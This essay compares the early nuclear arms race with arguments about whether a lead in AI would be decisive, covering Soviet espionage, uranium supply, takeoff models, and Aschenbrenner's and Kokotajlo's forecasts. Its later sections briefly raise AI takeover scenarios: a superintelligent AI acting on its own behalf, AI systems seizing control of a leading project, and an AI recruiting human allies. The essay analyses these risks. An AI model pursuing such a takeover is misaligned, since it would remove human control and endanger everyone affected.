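Soviet physics was strong before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain and calculated that a uranium bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. The German invasion that June stopped their work. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) records Holloway's argument that such physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

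Early intelligence made little difference. The MAUD Committee's finding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports from his British spies were a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it a few months later. Holloway thinks the project had at most about a thousand people in early 1945. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by then but felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb.

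Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds by proving that a bomb was possible, so a government that paid for one could now expect to get it. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important atomic secrets, and the United States could not use the weapon without revealing it. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

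By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people, almost five times as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. About half of them mined uranium or searched for it, mostly in Eastern Europe. More than 200,000 worked in construction, including many prisoners from Stalin's labour camps.

The war had devastated the Soviet Union, but the historian Michael Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that coercion made up for its poverty. Stalin could take resources from a hungry population without facing unrest, and he could remove factories from the countries his army occupied. The scientists were also afraid, and told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then used the same list to award medals, so that everyone he had planned to shoot became a Hero of Socialist Labour. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the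 scientists could have suffered badly if they had failed.

### What the spies supplied

The table gives the main items and dates from Ord's account. Some of the attributions are uncertain.

| Date | Source | What the Soviet Union learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Perhaps Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | Reactors can run on natural uranium, and they make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb |
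| Spring 1943 | An unidentified source | Summaries of 237 secret American papers |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb, and how to purify plutonium |
| February 1945 | Perhaps Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| Probably 1945 | George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the initiator |
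| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator |
| October 1945 | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos | Very detailed information on the implosion bomb |

By one Soviet estimate, the atomic spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, also passed on samples of purified uranium. Some spies may still be unidentified. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019), two historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, some 70 years after his spying. They were still waiting for files that might show exactly what he had worked on there.

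The most valuable thing the Soviet Union learned from Fuchs and Hall was that plutonium would fizzle in a gun-type bomb, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by Gordin. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment with, so they could not have discovered this for themselves.

Gordin stresses that the spies' reports were incomplete and could have been deliberate misinformation, so experts had to check them. Separate teams repeated some of the work without knowing why. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence. Kurchatov had to hide its origin, so he presented stolen ideas as his own. His colleagues admired his scientific intuition, and some were upset to learn decades later that the ideas had come from espionage.

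### How much time spying saved

Historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, gives "a year or two" and cites Holloway's book. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates two years, mainly because the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 and without spies would have learned of it in August 1945.

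That gap of 29 months probably overstates the benefit. For most of it, Kurchatov had few people and very little uranium, so he could not have built a large reactor however well he understood one. Implosion is the stronger reason to think that spying saved at least a year. Without spies, Soviet scientists might have planned a gun-type plutonium bomb and discovered that it would not work only when their reactor began to produce plutonium, shortly before the actual test. They would then have had to develop implosion, which had taken the Americans about a year.

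If spying did save one to two years, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without it. Holloway cautions against overrating espionage, mainly because the Soviet Union had physicists who could use the information and could have managed without it. The programme's troubles after 1945 also had little to do with missing designs. The engineers had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for repairs, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

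On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Americans also published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project. Groves expected knowledge to spread as his scientists went home, and he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. The report described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Szilard complained that it showed other countries which approach to take.

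Ord thinks the report helped the Soviet Union only a little, mainly by confirming what the spies had said. But its editors had accidentally left in a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor can stop. They removed the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. Barton Bernstein, another contributor to the reviews by Schweber and colleagues, says it remains unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

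Other attempts at secrecy also backfired. During the war the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. When Kurchatov asked the United States for tons of uranium compounds as wartime aid, Groves worried that a refusal would reveal the American project, so he sent half a ton of uranium salts and about a kilogram of uranium metal. The shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

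### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves also tried to protect the monopoly by buying up the world's uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust for this purpose, with Groves as chair. That year he bought more than 3.4 million pounds (about 1,500 tonnes) from the Belgian Congo alone, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2018).

The plan looked feasible because geologists thought uranium was rare. According to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, they believed most of it lay in a few rich deposits in the Congo, Canada and Czechoslovakia. By the end of 1943, as the Historical Association notes, Groves controlled the Congolese and Canadian deposits. Groves (1945) reported in December that the countries in the Trust controlled 97 per cent of uranium output.

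That figure covered only countries that were already producing uranium. Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. In his letter, Groves also mentioned large deposits of lower-grade ore that could soon become commercial, 40 per cent of them in Sweden, outside the Trust's control. Uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful for a government willing to mine low-grade ore.

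The uranium shortage still delayed the Soviet bomb. In August 1945 Kurchatov's project had no assured source of uranium, although *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the foundations of the Soviet nuclear project to earlier prospecting by Soviet scientists. German stocks helped at first. Khariton and another physicist found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. American troops had already removed about a thousand tons from land about to become part of the Soviet zone.

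German experts helped the Soviet Union turn uranium ore into metal. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium for the German project, became a leading figure at a plant near Moscow and the only German to receive the highest Soviet honour for the bomb. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of eastern Germany. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from Eastern Europe. Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best ore the Americans controlled, but Stalin had enough workers to mine and process it.

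Captured uranium saved the Soviet Union a year, the same as the lower estimate for spying, but the two savings should not be added together. The physicists needed both plutonium from a reactor and a bomb design, so getting either one sooner helped only if they also had the other.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Nearly all American estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb were too late. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant came close in September 1944, when they warned Stimson that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Most later forecasts were less accurate.

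| Date of forecast | Who made it | When they expected the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | Up to about 1955 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, assuming complete Soviet secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
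| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

The last forecast before the test came five days earlier. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts wrote another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter (1948), the CIA's director, had admitted to Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the agency was mostly projecting from American, British and Canadian experience. He expected the Soviet Union to have between 20 and 50 bombs at most by 1955.

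The belief in a uranium shortage misled the analysts. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), an informant revealed in January 1947 that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts saw that this quantity implied two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to run them.

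By the summer of 1948 the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet uranium, but it kept mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Its analysts also did not think the Soviet Union had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project, and they still did not think so in July 1950, nearly a year after the first Soviet test.

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew about the uranium purchases and understood how hard it was to build the factories, so he expected a long delay. In 1948 he still said the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to match the American achievement, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves was right about which obstacles would slow the Soviet Union most, but in Gordin's view he underestimated how far Stalin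 could force the economy to overcome them.

Many of the other forecasts were vague. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, testing one or building a stockpile, and many forecasters kept predicting "five years" even as the years passed. Soviet planners were too optimistic. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, so the test that seemed early to officials in Washington was about two years behind his original schedule.

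### How the Americans detected the test

Stalin did not announce the Soviet atomic test, because he did not want the Americans to speed up their own work. But on 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found more radioactivity on them than usual. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

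More aircraft, including British ones flying north of Scotland, collected samples, and the US Navy tested rainwater. Laboratories found the products of recent fission, and their analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around its core. Meteorologists traced the winds back and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August. A panel under Bush confirmed the finding, and Truman, who had been reluctant to believe it, announced it on 23 September.

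The American system for detecting nuclear tests had only been operating routinely since the spring of 1949, so the United States might well have missed a Soviet test a year or two earlier. The Modern War Institute doubts that there will be any equivalent of the system's filters for detecting superintelligence. A rival might not know when another country had built it, and even its developers might take time to recognise what they had.

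### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the United States could try to stay ahead by building a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light atomic nuclei fuse. The government's scientific advisers opposed building it, partly on moral grounds. In January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

Soviet scientists had already been working on a hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the weapon. In the group that did not see Fuchs's material, Andrei Sakharov proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. Participants at a meeting in the summer of 1949 recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did nothing. After Truman's announcement he immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before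 the end of February.

Truman's decision therefore sped up the Soviet programme but did not start it. If the United States had held back, Soviet work might have gone more slowly, but Sakharov would still have had his idea, and Stalin might have approved it once he had an atomic bomb.

The Americans tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The following August, the Soviet Union tested Sakharov's bomb, which yielded about 400 kilotons and got most of its energy from fission. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists worked out the final design themselves, although debris from American tests in 1954 had shown them that a large fusion bomb was possible. Once again, the Americans could not test or use the weapon without revealing that it worked.

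Ord dates the main nuclear technologies as follows. The numbers in brackets are the years behind the United States.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

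Some of these dates are debatable. The Soviet lag on the fusion bomb is three years if measured to the first true Soviet one. Britain's missiles in 1968 were American Polaris missiles, bought for its submarines. The missile dates for the two superpowers are when the missiles entered service, but the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did.

Whichever of these dates is used, the Soviet Union was at most about four years behind. The United States stayed ahead by moving to the next weapon, but its monopoly on that weapon lasted no longer than the first.

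The hydrogen bomb made the American arsenal far more destructive. Holloway recalls a later study from Sarov, the Soviet counterpart to Los Alamos. It concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union, but that its 1957 arsenal, which included hydrogen bombs, could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. But by then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. The new weapon did more to make war destructive for everyone than to help the United States dictate terms.

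### What outlasted the monopoly

The American lead in numbers lasted much longer than the monopoly. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. According to Holloway, the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960 and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the American total, mainly because they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals. The build-up took until the 1970s.

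This numerical superiority came partly from being first, since the United States already had reactors, enrichment plants and experienced designers in 1949. But the United States built most of its weapons in the 1950s, with money that the Soviet Union did not have. A richer country could have built more weapons than its rival even if it had tested its first bomb later.

American nuclear superiority was also hard to use. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader after Stalin, made nuclear threats over Berlin despite having the smaller arsenal. He told his generals in 1959 that even victory in a war could be catastrophic. In their letters during the Cuban missile crisis, he and President Kennedy each appealed to the other's understanding of this danger. The Soviet arsenal was already large enough to make an American attack extremely dangerous.

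The national laboratories also outlasted the war. Los Alamos continued to design weapons, and the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. The laboratories kept skilled people and equipment together, which was an advantage in developing the next weapon. But the Soviet Union had founded its own weapons laboratory in 1946, so laboratories like these helped both sides continue the race.

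The alliances are the best candidate for a lasting gain from building the bomb first. In 1949 the United States promised to defend Western Europe, and that promise still stands. It has made similar promises to Japan and South Korea. This protection probably helped persuade West Germany and Japan not to build their own bombs, though Britain and France built theirs anyway. Being first may have helped the United States become the centre of the Western alliance. It has kept that position for more than seventy years, even though it never led the Soviet Union in nuclear technology by more than about four years.

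## The argument that an AI lead would be decisive

The American leads in nuclear weapons lasted for years but did not let the United States dictate terms. People who think an AI lead would be decisive often mean a shorter one, sometimes only a few months. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress that used to take years takes a few months. Nick Bostrom set out the argument in 2014, and in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner used it to argue for a government project.

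### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks at six technologies the superpowers raced to develop. By his rough count, the second superpower was 49 months behind the first on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on launching a satellite, 1 on putting a person in space, 4 on the intercontinental missile, and 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

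Whether gaps like these would matter in AI depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, with none overwhelmingly ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. Bostrom imagines one that lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to become a superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

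Rivals can shorten a lead by copying. Bostrom thinks this may work less well against a project that is very far ahead, because its followers may not be able to use what they copy. If an AI did its own research, rivals would also have no disgruntled employees to bribe or poach. And secrets that don't require factories can sometimes be kept for years. British intelligence had two of the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

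Shulman (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that rivals only months behind could be many technological generations behind. He argued that a gap of that size would be much more likely than a single new generation of technology to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed states.

Bostrom also offers a simple equation for the takeoff. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort going into improving it (O, for "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (R, for "recalcitrance"):

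dI/dt = O / R

If the difficulty stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, so that O equals I, growth is exponential. In a more dramatic version, improvement gets easier as the system gets better (R = 1/I), while people supply a constant amount of effort. The system's capability at first doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable. By the same equation, a rival six months behind would then be less than four times as capable as at its own crossover. Bostrom meant this only as an illustration, and said it was unclear how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI.

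### How a lead could compound

A simple model shows how a six-month lead could become a large gap in capability. Suppose two labs each double their capability every six months and one is six months ahead, so the leader is twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose that above some threshold AI does most of the research, and capability doubles every month. The leader crosses the threshold six months before the follower. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has doubled six more times, so it is 64 times as capable. After that both labs double every month, and the ratio stays at 64.

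The leader is still six months ahead, but each month now brings much more progress. If the lead is L months and capability doubles every d months above the threshold, the leader's final advantage is 2^(L/d). If d is 1, a three-month lead, which was worth a factor of 1.4 below the threshold, is worth a factor of 8, and a one-month lead is worth a factor of only 2.

Aschenbrenner's figures are more extreme. His summary, *Situational Awareness* on For Our Posterity, puts ordinary algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or about a factor of three. He thinks automated researchers could compress a decade of such progress into a year or less. If they took a year, the doubling time would fall from about seven months to about three weeks, and a six-month lead would amount to a factor of about 300.

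Nuclear weapons did not produce a lead that widened by itself, because a bomb did not help to build the next one. Bombs came from reactors, enrichment plants and engineers, and a larger stockpile did not make these any faster. The American stockpile grew quickly in 1948 and 1949 while the Soviet Union built its own factories at its own pace. This history supports the claim that a determined project can open a gap of several years, even with spies inside it. The further claim that an AI lead would widen by itself depends on AI being able to do its designers' work, and the evidence on how far it already does so is the labs' recent record.

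### What could shrink the gap

The factor of 64 assumes that nothing leaks, that research never runs short of chips or power, and that the leader never slows down. The table starts from the same six-month lead and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Leader's advantage |
|---|---:|
| None | 64 |
| The leader pauses for three months at the threshold to check that its AI is safe | 8 |
| Leaked ideas let the follower double every two months once the leader has crossed the threshold | 4 |
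| Experiments need so much compute that capability above the threshold doubles only every three months | 4 |
| The follower steals the model as the leader crosses the threshold and has it running a month later | 2 |
| Rapid growth stops after three doublings for lack of chips or power | 11 for three months, then back to 2 |

Theft does the most damage to a lead, because a follower with a stolen model and enough compute is behind only by the age of its copy, even if its own research is poor. The worry is realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese government has probably already penetrated those labs.

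If a shortage of chips or electricity soon ends rapid growth, the leader gets a large advantage that it knows will disappear. It then has a reason to use the advantage quickly, as advocates of preventive war urged in the late 1940s.

The effect of a pause matters to Aschenbrenner because he wants the leader to be far enough ahead to pause. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines it using six months of its lead to make sure that the AI is safe. If the United States led China by only two months, he expects that it would race ahead without stopping.

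### From capability to power

A 64-fold lead in capability would not give a country 64 times the power, and it is unclear what the number measures. Aschenbrenner uses effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, he treats about five orders of magnitude of effective compute as a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart. He compares that leap to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. On this logarithmic scale, a factor of 64 is a little over a third of a leap. That would be a large commercial advantage, but it is unclear whether it would win a war.

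Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead could be decisive because it would produce new weapons. He imagines billions of automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors could locate nuclear submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy had. The leader could then destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

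*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials any such route to power needs, how long the leader must control the AI, and how others could counter it. Drones and interceptors need factories, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to build them. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, so Aschenbrenner's fastest scenario relies partly on hacking to shut down an enemy's forces.

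But *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that an attacker must destroy nearly all of a nuclear power's silos, mobile launchers and submarines at once. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines would have only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all, if the chances were independent. Even a government that was sure its AI was far better than its rival's might not want to take that risk.

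An AI lead could also bring power through the economy. Paul Christiano, in a reply to Bostrom published with Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team might only need to beat the world's armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that AI looks better suited to production than to war.

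This objection is much weaker against a large project. Stargate, a plan for American AI infrastructure, began as a four-year investment of $500 billion, or $125 billion a year. By Christiano's reasoning, a project of that size would need to become about 80 times as productive. A country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold increase to match everyone else combined.

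The owner of the best AI may also have good reasons to sell it. Grace notes that an AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if its copies worked for many different people. She likewise doubts that a lone inventor of writing should have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

### Why a government might hold back

Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945 and 1949, or at least could have obtained one by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy the industry behind any rival programme. The suggestion that it already had one looks too generous, because the Harmon committee doubted that bombing would force a surrender, though many more bombs might have changed that.

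He gives several reasons why people with such an advantage might not use it. Governments usually value additional territory less than what they already have, so they will not stake everything on a small chance of ruling the world. Leaders often follow moral rules, or simply act as they think someone in their position should. They also do not know what would follow a takeover. Members of a group that seized power would have to worry about each other, too. If sixty people out of a hundred can take control and exclude the rest, thirty-five of those sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five.

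The last reason is that conquering the world with atomic bombs would have meant killing enormous numbers of people. Bostrom expects a first strike would be far more tempting if a country could disarm all others at the press of a button, with no deaths and little damage. He also thinks a superintelligent AI acting on its own behalf might have few of the other inhibitions, and that as a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

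If he is right, American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence about how the holder of a much larger advantage would behave. Rivals can follow this reasoning too, which gives them a motive to stop the leader before it gains such an advantage.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Bostrom could not rule out that a lone hacker would build the first superintelligence, and he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. By 2024 Aschenbrenner expected it to take a cluster of chips costing a trillion dollars. At that scale, a government can hardly fail to notice the leading projects. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts how the American government would come to take charge:

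1. By 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperforms people with doctorates at raw problem-solving.
2. Scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration helps, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems by itself or helps a novice make a biological weapon.
3. In 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington begin to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The discovery of Chinese spies in the labs may settle the matter.
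4. Between late 2026 and 2028 the project starts. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.
5. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

He bases this partly on the atomic bomb, which a few physicists took seriously long before the government did, and partly on the Covid pandemic, when American officials went from dismissing the threat to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it within weeks.

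The argument depends mostly on secrecy. Aschenbrenner expects Western labs to have algorithms that give them the same advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At the growth rates he assumes for compute and algorithms together, that is a lead of one or two years. But he thinks China could make enough chips and would have little trouble powering them, since in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China could also steal the algorithms or the weights, the American lead would be gone. In his view, only the state can prevent this, because only the state can vet and watch the researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, and defend the data centres against attack.

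Once ahead, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that agreed not to build their own, and enforce the ban if necessary. Aschenbrenner compares this to the offer of civilian nuclear technology that accompanied the non-proliferation treaty. The proposal also resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected partly because it would have made the American lead permanent.

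The argument gives the government strong reasons to protect the labs and control what they build. It is less convincing as a case that the labs must be merged into a single project. If ordinary defence contracts count as a government project, as Aschenbrenner allows, his prediction of one will probably come true, but the result would not much resemble the Manhattan Project.

### How his forecasts have turned out

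Aschenbrenner gave dates for his predictions, so others can check them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* tries to do this, as do *How did Leopold do?* (2026), for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which is partly AI-written. On the whole, his predictions about technology have been more accurate than those about politics.

He was right that AI would soon outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus scored 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3 per cent. About four months before OpenAI launched its o1 model, he also foresaw how much models would gain from thinking longer before answering. He recognised early that electricity would limit data-centre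 construction in America.

The accuracy of his revenue forecast depends on what counts as AI revenue. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* put the best annual rate at $60 billion, well short of the $100 billion he forecast. But S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) gives $337 billion for infrastructure alone in 2025, including chips, storage and networking. His forecast was too low if sales of equipment to AI developers count.

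The government did much less than Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions. Washington had also loosened its controls on chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Aschenbrenner's dates for the project run to 2028, so he could still be right.

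He also warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). One reader of *How did Leopold do?* saw no sign of such a theft, but another thought it was too soon to expect evidence.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers made their own advances and released strong open-weight models. Aschenbrenner had expected such models to fall a couple of years behind. The scorecard's author counts this as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, and in a comment on *How did Leopold do?* puts the best of them three to six months behind the frontier. This miss matters more to the argument than the revenue figures do. Rivals can learn a lot from published papers and from how the leader's products behave, so a lead can shrink even if nobody steals anything. Moving researchers to a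 secure site would only partly prevent that.

### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI took off gradually. He assumed, following Christiano, that the change would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could try to keep its lead by hoarding its innovations, since it would have everything that others published as well as its own secrets.

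One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. A project that hoards its technology also has no revenue, so rivals that sell theirs may soon be able to outspend it. Investors can cover the losses for a few years, but a government could fund such a project from taxes, so hoarding is more plausible for a state than for a company.

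Kokotajlo himself found the mistake he considers most important. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals need a year to discover that many, the project is a year ahead. If the rivals become ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks.

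If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader speeds up along with its rivals and keeps its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, however, most of its acceleration comes from work that speeds up its rivals equally, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

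The two labs in the worked example avoid this problem because the follower gains nothing from the leader's faster research until the follower crosses the threshold itself. Much of the disagreement about AI leads is about whether that assumption is realistic. A small lead can become enormous if the speed-up stays inside one project, but the leader gains little if AI tools and ideas spread as they improve, because everyone then speeds up together.

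Kokotajlo still accepted part of the argument. He thought that a single company with 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that secrets might become easier to keep, because research could speed up far more than spying. Christiano had agreed that a major power, though not a company, could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

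Kokotajlo replied that small groups often take over large ones from within. He expected a company to capture the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fight it. In the discussion of Grace's summary, he also cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men took over empires of millions. Other readers objected that disease had helped the Spanish and that many local people had joined them. Kokotajlo thought an AI would find human allies in the same way.

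By then he was less worried about a human group winning than about AI systems taking control of the leading project. He has since turned to ways to avoid the race. Lawfare discussed one plan, *AI 2040*, in a podcast. Kokotajlo and many co-authors propose delaying superintelligence, with the United States and China making their AI research highly transparent to each other.

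## Government plans for an AI Manhattan Project

American officials and their advisers have used the name "Manhattan Project" for two different ideas. In November 2024 a commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, but Congress has not created the programme. A year later the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is under way, but its funding as a share of the economy is a tiny fraction of the wartime project's, and it does not have a single thing to build.

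### The call for a race to AGI

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and ..." artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission also recommended that the Pentagon help make the project a priority. The wartime Manhattan Project similarly had the highest priority for scarce materials from September 1942.

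The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard long before the second, so it is unclear when the project would be finished. The wartime Manhattan Project could determine whether it had succeeded by testing a bomb in the desert.

The evidence for a race was thin. The report described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across several emerging technologies, with each country ahead in some (quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*). This does not show that China was close to AGI or had a project to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. His argument supports using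 AI early and widely more than it supports racing to own one system.

The Commission stressed partnerships with private companies but did not set out an investment strategy. Roosevelt, by contrast, had the National Academy's estimates of how much material, money and time a bomb would take.

### The Genesis Mission

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described AI as "Manhattan Project 2". The name suits his department, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project. In November President Trump gave the department an AI programme by executive order. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

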